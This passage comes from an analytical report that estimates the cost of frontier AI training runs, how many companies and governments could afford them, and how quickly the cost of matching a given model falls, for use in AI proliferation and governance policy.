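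The ranges are rough, and a different choice could reverse the order of adjacent items in the ranking. Epoch AI varied the lifespan of the equipment in its model of a one-gigawatt site and found a similarly large effect. The yearly cost was $8.5 billion in the base case, about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

The low end of the utilization range is from Denain and Wu, and the high end is what Meta achieved when it pre-trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. Better software can raise utilization further. In Patel and Nishball's 2025 benchmarks, utilization on a small H100 cluster rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 with no change in hardware, which cuts the cost of a given run by more than a third. Shorter number formats also lower the cost. Patel and Nishball's 2024 article estimates that 100,000 H100s could do about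 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers. The $475 million in the example would then buy computation at $79 million per 10^26 FLOP instead of $186 million.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the cost. If a third of the example's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, that third would take 240 million chip-hours and the rest would take 160 million. The whole run would then cost 67 percent more under every method.

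Estimates of a cluster's purchase price are less uncertain than estimates of amortized cost because they need fewer inputs. Cottier and colleagues consider their purchase price estimates accurate to within a factor of two for clusters of Nvidia chips. The purchase price matters most for barriers to entry, and it is also the easiest figure to estimate if the number of chips is known.

If the run is spread over a full year, its 240 million chip-hours require only about 27,400 chips, which cost $1.1 billion, and the user cost with electricity falls slightly to $442 million. According to Epoch AI, longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018. But a developer that starts later can use better methods and cheaper chips, so at some point extending a run is worse than starting a shorter one later.

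### Adding the cost of development

The figures so far leave out experiments and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence is older and fairly thin. Smaller versions of GPT-3 account for at least 14 percent of its computation, not counting failed runs. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63 percent. The developers of OPT-175B put their total computation at roughly twice that of the largest run. Allowing for experiments and failed runs raises the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4 to about $90 million.

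Denain and Wu's company-wide figures imply much larger multiples, from 4.4 at MiniMax to 10.4 at OpenAI, though these probably overstate what a single model needs.

| Multiple of the final run | Basis | User cost with electricity | Rent at $2.74 | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Cottier and colleagues, low | $570 million | $790 million | 120 days |
| 2.2 | Cottier and colleagues, median | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 220 days |
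| 4 | Cottier and colleagues, high | $1.9 billion | $2.6 billion | 400 days |
| 8.1 | Z.ai, 2024–25 | $3.9 billion | $5.3 billion | 810 days |
| 10.4 | OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $6.9 billion | 1,040 days |

The user costs in the lower rows are somewhat too high, because a cluster loses less value in its second year than in its first. None of the rows include salaries, which would add to the cost.

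The purchase price stays at $4 billion if an owner runs its experiments on the cluster it has already bought, but the project takes longer. If the whole project uses 2.2 times the compute of the final run, it takes a little over seven months, and at 10.4 times it takes almost three years. A company that wanted the model sooner would have to buy more chips. Renting at $2.74 costs more than buying the hardware once the project uses more than about six times the compute of the final run, and the renter doesn't own the chips afterward.

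## How many actors could afford a run?

The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s costs about $475 million for a company that already owns the chips, while a group that has to buy them needs $4 billion. To estimate the number of possible developers from either figure, an analyst first has to decide how large a run it takes to produce a dangerous capability. Most counts instead use a legal threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, which isn't necessarily the point where models become dangerous.

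### How much computation does a dangerous capability need?

Nobody has published a reliable FLOP figure for any dangerous capability. Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, are written in terms of what a model can do. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its biology threshold at a model whose help would let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert make a new biological threat. For hacking, the model has to be effective in real-world operations. The framework gives no probabilities, and the evaluation scored it zero on that point.

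*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common method for setting thresholds, starting from expected harm. It derives a minimum threshold for cyber risk, with large uncertainties. For biology, it lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon. Without an agreed measure of a capability, nobody can say how much training is needed to reach it.

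Computation is still useful as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that developers can't easily avoid a compute threshold, because training the same design with less computation produces a weaker model. This holds only while methods stay the same, and the paper accepts that better algorithms will let poorer groups catch up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it only roughly indicates what a model can do, which only roughly indicates the harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would therefore allow a large run to move a model into a stricter category, but not a small run to move it out.

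Epoch AI has a rough measure of how loosely benchmark scores track training computation. It used the scores to estimate the training computation of some secretive developers' models, and checked the method on models whose computation it already knew. In that check, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2, for example, had the scores of a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP but had used only 1.0 × 10^24. Cost estimates based on this method would be off by similar factors.

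Bigger runs don't always produce better models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

A developer can also make up for a small training run by using more computation when running the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much computation on each answer. Many current techniques stop helping well before that point, and overcoming this limit takes a lot of research. But a count based only on training computation will miss some actors who could reach a dangerous level of capability this way.

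The most direct evidence on biology comes from two developers' tests. Meta found that Llama 3 gave no significant help to people with little or moderate skill who were planning a biological or chemical attack. The largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In a similar trial in 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold, and could not rule out that the model needed the company's stronger safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. So general models may have begun to give real help at around 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The two trials weren't identical, however, and Anthropic's later training methods probably explain part of the difference in results.

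The evidence suggests that smaller developers are behind in hacking, but not by much. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-6 Astra was later reported to score 100 percent. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

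Z.ai's GLM 5.3, the model that built the Firefox exploits, is closer to the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Z.ai probably reached that level with a small fraction of Anthropic's research budget.

Specialized biology models may need much less computation than general ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that the computation used for the leading biology models is growing two- to fourfold a year, but says it's unclear whether these models need new data on dangerous pathogens to become harmful. If they do, the cost of a run is a poor guide to who could build a harmful model.

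A reasonable estimate of the training compute a skilled developer would need in 2026 is 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP is consistent with this range. The compute needed for a particular capability could easily be several times higher or lower, and it falls as methods improve.

### What different actors have to raise

The table scales the costs of the 100-day run to three sizes. Each row uses the cost that limits that kind of actor.

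| Actor | Cost that matters | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns chips already | User cost with electricity | $19 million | $186 million | $1.9 billion |
| Rents, with its methods already developed | Rent at $2.74 an hour | $26 million | $257 million | $2.6 billion |
| Newcomer that rents | Rent for the run and its experiments (2.2 times the run) | $56 million | $565 million | $5.6 billion |
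| Can't rent, has a data center | Purchase of the cluster | $156 million | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Can't rent, has no data center | Purchase and construction | $238 million | $2.4 billion | $24 billion |

Few organizations own chips on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Any of the five could train a 10^26 FLOP model for $186 million without borrowing, and the main drawback would be that its chips couldn't do other work in the meantime.

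Most of the companies that build frontier models own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last column shows how much of that the 100,000-chip cluster would occupy for 100 days.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval | Owns or rents | Share taken by the example run |
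|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company owns | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent owns most | 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Owns most | 16% |

All five could do the run several times over, and they have grown since. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, but on long contracts, so the chips for the next run are already paid for or promised. This makes them more like owners than like a company looking for chips on the open market.

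MiniMax and Z.ai are more typical renters. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research computing, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, both less than the rent for a single 10^26 FLOP run. A 10^25 FLOP run would take 18 percent of MiniMax's budget and 12 percent of Z.ai's. Those shares are close to the shares the companies actually spent on final runs, so each could afford roughly one run of that size in 2025 alongside its experiments.

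Newcomers also have to pay for experiments, staff and mistakes, but several have managed it. Inflection, an American startup founded in 2022, reported using 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2 the following year. Mistral, a French company, released Mistral Large within a year of its founding, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Both companies had well-known researchers and hundreds of millions of dollars from investors. A group with the same money but without such researchers would probably have to spend far more than an estimate based on the 2.2 multiple.

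Price isn't much of an obstacle for larger states. A government that spends $100 billion a year could pay for the cluster and building for a 10^26 FLOP run with 2.4 percent of one year's budget. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways a government might hide chips from other countries. It could smuggle them in without formal records, put them in military data centers that inspectors can't enter, or stockpile them before an international ban. Researchers may be harder to hide. Barnett argues that the number who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a secret program that recruited the best of them might attract attention.

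A criminal or terrorist group would find even a 10^25 FLOP run difficult. Spread over a year, the run would need about 1,100 H100s, which would cost $43 million with their servers and network and draw about 1.6 megawatts. A few criminal organizations could raise that amount, but they would also have to buy the controlled chips without being noticed, keep them running, and hire people who could train a model on them. Such a group has much cheaper ways to get a capable model.

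Barnett also considers distributed training, in which a developer splits one run among several small clusters. The run still needs about as much computation in total, so the cost hardly falls, but each site is small enough to escape a rule that covers only large clusters. If the technique keeps improving, the need for secrecy will constrain developers less.

### How many developers have trained such models?

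Epoch AI's most detailed list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from mid-2025, has 33 entries from only 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai had two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Only two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the Opus 4 estimate was speculative.

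The list covers only models that developers have announced, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22. It also leaves out everyone who could have paid for such a run but didn't, including most large companies and governments. So at least twelve actors could afford a 10^25 FLOP run in 2025.

More recent totals are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 percent of that computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead started with the likely size of the largest run.

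| Threshold | Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | Epoch AI, start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) | |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) | About 30 (10–80) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) | |

The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90 percent intervals, and Epoch AI's range spans its conservative and aggressive scenarios. The two forecasts give similar figures for 10^26 FLOP, but they aren't fully independent because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Their central figures may be somewhat high, since no run with a public estimate has yet passed 10^27 FLOP.

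These are counts of models, and there are far fewer developers. The 2025 list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 77 models would come from about 28 developers, and 24 models from about nine. The ratio has probably risen as the leading companies release more models, so the true number of developers may be lower. The counts also include old models from any company that has stopped training large ones.

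The supply of chips sets a rough upper limit on how many developers can do a frontier run. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run uses half of the year's training computation, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it uses 5 percent, at most 20 can. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025. That would be enough for about 160 simultaneous runs like the example if the chips did nothing else, or about 46 if the five big US owners kept theirs for other work.

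### How the choice of cost changes the count

Suppose the number of actors that can spend at least B on a project follows a power law:

N(B) = C × B^(−a)

Here C sets the overall number of actors, and a determines how quickly the number falls as the price rises. If a is 1, doubling the price halves the number of actors that can pay it. If an analyst switches to a costing that makes the same run k times as expensive, the count becomes

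C × (kB)^(−a) = N(B) / k^a

The comparison between two costings therefore depends only on k and a.

In the example run, the chips' loss of value plus electricity comes to $369 million. Renting the chips costs 1.8 times as much, and buying them costs 11 times as much. Of every 100 actors that could pay the $369 million, the table shows how many could also pay the rent and how many could pay the purchase price.

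| Value of a | Could pay the rent (k = 2) | Could buy the cluster (k = 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 3 |

For any of these values, using rent instead of amortized cost changes the number of actors who could afford a run by less than a factor of three. Using the purchase price divides that number by 3 to 36. An estimate that 100 actors could repeat a run that "cost $369 million" may be far too high if those actors would have to buy the chips.

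Nobody has measured the exponent *a* for the budgets of potential AI developers, but there are two partial checks. Kumar and Manning's central forecasts for 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, 24 above 10^26 and 2 above 10^27. The first drop implies an *a* of about 0.5 and the second about 1.1. The other check is computing power. The five largest developers each had at least 615,000 H100 equivalents and the largest had 1.74 million, which implies an *a* of about 1.5, though this rests on five uncertain estimates.

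These checks suggest that *a* isn't constant and gets larger toward the frontier. Kumar and Manning's data show why. They find that models ten times as large get about ten times as much of the total computation, so there are roughly as many models in each tenfold range of size. They forecast about 7 new models a year within a factor of 3 of the largest run, 15 within a factor of 10, and 22 within a factor of 32. If this pattern holds, an elevenfold increase in price subtracts about 16 from the count, whatever the starting number, so a count of 22 falls to 6 and a count of 15 falls to zero.

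The choice of costing therefore matters most for the largest runs, where few actors can pay even the lowest price, and much less for runs far below the frontier, where a is small. Both checks measure only what AI developers have done, so they leave out actors such as a rich government or an oil company that has never trained a large model. Including such actors could change a considerably.

One price for everybody is also the wrong model, because actors face different prices. Suppose that of 100 actors with $369 million to spend, 10 own chips, 60 can rent and 30 can do neither. If budgets in each group follow the same curve and a is 1, the number that can carry out the run is

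10 + 60/2 + 30/11 ≈ 43

When a is 0.5, about 61 actors could afford a run. Using the amortized cost for everyone gives 100, and using the purchase price for everyone gives 9 or 30. The split among the three groups is invented, but it shows that a count requires an estimate of how many actors have access to chips, as well as how much money they have.

### When money isn't enough

On-demand H100s were sold out in early 2026, so even companies with enough money couldn't rent them. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the shortage. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The rent is up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025.

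OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if their combined share started at 20 percent and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, the share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five.

Other developers wouldn't necessarily have less computing power to rent. If the world's total tripled every year for five years, as the illustration assumes, the fifth or so that remained would be more than 50 times as large as everything other developers use today. Growth that fast may not last, but the absolute amount matters more than the share for proliferation. Barnett similarly argues that tracking most chips may not be enough, because even if most are in a few large data centers, the rest could be enough for a large run that nobody monitors.

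Governments can also restrict who can rent AI chips. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The US chip rule of November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

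A Chinese developer that has to buy a cluster instead of renting one needs about six times as much money for a 10^26 FLOP run, $1.6 billion instead of $257 million. The formula suggests that 16 percent of the developers that could afford to rent could also afford to buy if a is 1, and 41 percent if a is 0.5. These figures assume that the developer can buy the same chips, but US export controls also restrict those purchases. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the chips that Chinese companies own include Huawei's and versions of American chips designed to comply with US rules. Epoch AI's figures exclude smuggled chips.

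The rule's effect on a company depends on where it rents computing power. MiniMax relies entirely on cloud providers for its research, but it may lose little if those providers use chips inside China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, losing access would delay an established developer but not stop it. A new company with no chips of its own and no domestic supplier might not be able to start.

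## How quickly does the cost of a given capability fall?

Training the best model gets more expensive over time, while matching an older one gets cheaper. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive runs grew about 2.4-fold each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) recount in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The faster the cost of matching a model falls, the sooner other actors can afford to do it.

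Matching an old model gets cheaper every year because computation gets cheaper and training methods improve. Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress. A developer that comes later also saves money because it knows what worked for others and can skip some experiments, but it can skip a given set only once.

### How efficiency helps followers and leaders

Pilz and colleagues describe training as converting money into FLOP, at a rate that depends on hardware, and then FLOP into performance, at a rate that depends on methods. When either rate improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

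If efficiency improves fourfold in a year, a model that cost $100 million at the start of the year costs $25 million by the end, and a leading developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $400 million a year earlier. Leading developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and followers get them later.

Leaders can also pull further ahead by spending more. If their spending grows 2.4-fold a year while efficiency improves fourfold, their effective investment grows 9.6-fold a year. A follower with a fixed budget gains only fourfold, which takes the leaders about seven months, so it would fall almost five months further behind every year. If the leaders' spending stopped growing, the lag would stay the same.

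For proliferation, the access effect matters more. Pilz and colleagues note that a lead is worth less when performance has a ceiling, as with handwritten digit recognition, which has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Likewise, a group that already has enough help to make a pathogen gains little from a better model.

The performance effect helps defenders, who can use the leaders' newer models to fix software flaws. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biotechnology, where an attacker may have a large advantage even against a defender with a better model.

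### Cheaper computation

Cottier and colleagues estimated that chips provide 1.38 times as much computation per dollar each year. Pilz and colleagues cite a similar rate, a doubling roughly every two years from 2006 to 2021, or 1.41 times as much each year.

Korinek and McKelvey's newer figures imply a slightly slower fall. They estimate that US spending on AI computing grew 5.9-fold between 2023 and 2025 while computation grew 9.8-fold, so the cost per unit fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year. They held the rental price of each type of chip constant, so the whole fall comes from newer chips replacing older ones. They also warn that counting FLOP misses improvements in memory and networking, so the true fall would be somewhat larger.

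Rents rose in 2026, so not every developer benefited from this drop in cost. According to EconoTimes' figures for late November, a B200 rented for more than three times as much as an H100 but does only about twice as much pre-training work. Developers renting the newer chip then would have paid more for the same computation.

### Better training methods

Korinek and McKelvey assume that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed performance falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. They found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

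A more controlled experiment gives a lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

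The experiment covered only published methods, so anyone could have made these gains. But the runs were tiny, using at most 10^19 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-1's. Patel and Han think carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which an experiment at this scale can't measure.

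Estimates that include post-training are higher. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) puts overall algorithmic progress at perhaps 4.5-fold a year on useful tasks such as software engineering, and somewhat below threefold on pre-training loss alone. The higher figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it is more relevant here because anyone using a model to build a weapon would use one that has had post-training.

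### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that developers usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's raw models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of text. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

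The AI evaluation nonprofit METR fitted two straight lines to the scores of the released models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The record doesn't include what each model cost, so it doesn't show that matching an old model is now getting cheaper seven times as fast. A developer can lower a model's loss with better methods or with a bigger run, and by the New York Times' estimates, GPT-6 Astra's run was nearly 50 times as large as GPT-4's.

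The slow years are just as hard to interpret. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A chart of loss alone would look flat even if a developer had reached the same loss with a much smaller run, which is exactly the kind of progress that helps followers.

The sudden change in 2026 may also have a simpler explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the average rate of decline is a better guide than the recent rate. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the fall of 2026, or about 0.04 a year, which is twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*,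 the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

### The price of using a model

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen much faster, and this decline gets more attention. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a decline of about 13-fold a year. For example, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly in early 2025, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

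The 30 cents and the $0.0004 are the costs of running o3 and Luna on one more question, after someone had paid to develop them. A group that can't get access to such a model still has to train its own, and the price per question is a poor guide to what that would cost.

Other studies of the same kind of price disagree widely.

| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
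| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model at each level of ability, adjusted for longer answers | 16-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold |

Roodman and Bye also found that the price falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. This explanation concerns market prices and does not apply to the cost of a training run. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens on each task. Epoch AI also cautions in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well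 on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general.

Using the wrong rate makes a large difference. At 13-fold a year, a $350 million run would cost $5 million after 1.7 years. At the rates for hardware and training methods, the same drop would take about three years.

### What followers have actually paid

A few cases allow a direct check, because someone reached a known level of performance at a known price.

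| What the follower matched | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test | Over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3 | At least $4.6 million in 2020 | A tenth as much in 2022 | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-4 | About $60 million in rent, released in March 2023 | $5.6 million in rent for DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.9-fold |

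The ImageNet and GPT-3 figures come from Pilz and colleagues, and the GPT-4 rent is Edelman's estimate. The GPT-4 row understates the fall, since DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. But people tend to write about the cheapest successes, so the table as a whole may overstate what a typical follower achieves. The fall in all three cases reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

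Magic, a small American AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that one of its models matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. The run cost about $500,000. A model from a run ten times as large, which cost about $4 million, beat every open base model that Magic tested.

The $500,000 covers only one run. Magic's two previous full-scale models, V3 and V4, together took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 36 times as many as the run that matched DeepSeek. At the same cost per FLOP, those two runs would have cost $14 million to $18 million, and Magic also trained many smaller models to test each change. In late 2024 its methods were 5.6 to 24 times less efficient than those of the open models it now beats, so part of its improvement since then was catching up.

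A follower that knew which changes to make could skip most of this. Denain and Wu list several ways to find out. Ideas spread through publications and rumors, a competitor can study how a model behaves, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. But Magic's announcement doesn't describe its changes in enough detail to copy them, and the leading companies publish even less.

The share of spending that goes to experiments gives a rough upper limit on how much a follower can save. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost 10.4 times as much as its final runs, while Cottier and colleagues' median estimate for developing a single model is 2.2 times the cost of the final run. A follower that got by with 2.2 instead of 10.4 would spend 4.7 times less. This is not a yearly saving, and it may overlap with the threefold yearly improvement, which already includes published methods.

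### When a run comes within a budget

If the cost of matching a model starts at C and falls g-fold a year, after t years it is C / g^t. It reaches a budget B after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

With hardware improving 1.38-fold a year and methods threefold, g is about 4.1, a slightly faster decline than in the documented cases. The newer estimates range from 1.3 to 1.4 for hardware and from 1.9 to 4.5 for methods, so g could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.2.

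The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s used up about $350 million of the hardware's value. The table shows how many years it would take for the cost of training an equally good model to fall to $5 million, under three ways of calculating the cost.

| Yearly improvement | g | Loss of value ($350 million) | Rent ($658 million) | Purchase ($4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.38, methods 3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
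| Hardware 1.38, methods 4.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Hardware 1.3, methods 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| No change in hardware, methods 3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in estimated cost change the date only modestly. A costing that is k times as high delays the date by ln(k)/ln(g) years. At a g of 4.1, doubling the cost adds half a year, and using the purchase price, which is about 11 times the loss of value, adds 1.7 years. An error in g can easily shift the date by more than that. On the loss-of-value costing, the date ranges from 2.3 to 4.7 years away, depending on g.

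By the same formula, the shortage that raised one-year H100 rents by 38 percent over the winter of 2025–26 would delay the date by less than three months if it happened once and rents then fell at the usual rate. If computation never got cheaper again, the wait would be 3.9 years instead of 3.0, and the purchase price would delay the date by 2.2 years instead of 1.7.

Owners are partly protected from a stall in hardware. If newer chips stopped being better value, old ones would stop becoming obsolete, and the owner's cost for the 100-day run would be little more than electricity and the return on capital, about $131 million in total. If methods alone kept improving threefold a year, that cost would fall to $5 million in 3.0 years, about as long as before. Renters and buyers would not benefit in this way, so a long shortage would widen the gap between those who already own chips and everyone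 else.

A buyer could also try to get the model sooner by running fewer chips for longer. Spreading the example run over a year cuts the purchase price of the chips from $4 billion to $1.1 billion, so the buyer can afford them 11 months earlier. But the run takes almost nine months longer, so the model is ready only about two months earlier.

A developer that is catching up can skip experiments, and the 4.7-fold saving brings the date forward by 1.1 years at a g of 4.1. A newcomer that has to pay for development at 2.2 times the cost of the final run would need nearly seven months more than the table suggests.

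Pilz and colleagues think governments should use this interval to prepare. The leading developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they found, and defenders would have until others could afford to build the same thing. If the central estimate is right, an actor with $5 million could match a $350 million run after about three years, but one with $50 million could match it after only 1.4 years.

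### A rate that may not be constant

The calculation assumes that g stays the same, but there is some evidence that it is rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

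If training methods everywhere improved twice as fast, the threefold gain would become ninefold, and the $350 million run would cost $5 million after 1.7 years. But METR's estimate is for one leading company, which keeps most of its methods to itself. The faster it improves, the further ahead it gets, and followers benefit only when its ideas leak out or others rediscover them. Pilz and colleagues also expected large developers to widen their lead, because they employ many of the best researchers and keep some improvements private.

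### Does the rate hold for dangerous capabilities?

Nobody has measured how fast the cost of reaching a particular dangerous capability falls. The estimates above use text prediction and general benchmarks as stand-ins. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its loss, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve. Performance improves smoothly as computation grows, but a capability can appear abruptly, so a steady fall in the cost of reaching a given loss doesn't show when a smaller run will be enough for an attack.

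Post-training makes pre-training loss a less reliable measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. An estimate based on loss would therefore miss about half of the recent progress in open models, and better methods alone may be reducing the cost of a given capability by more than threefold a year.

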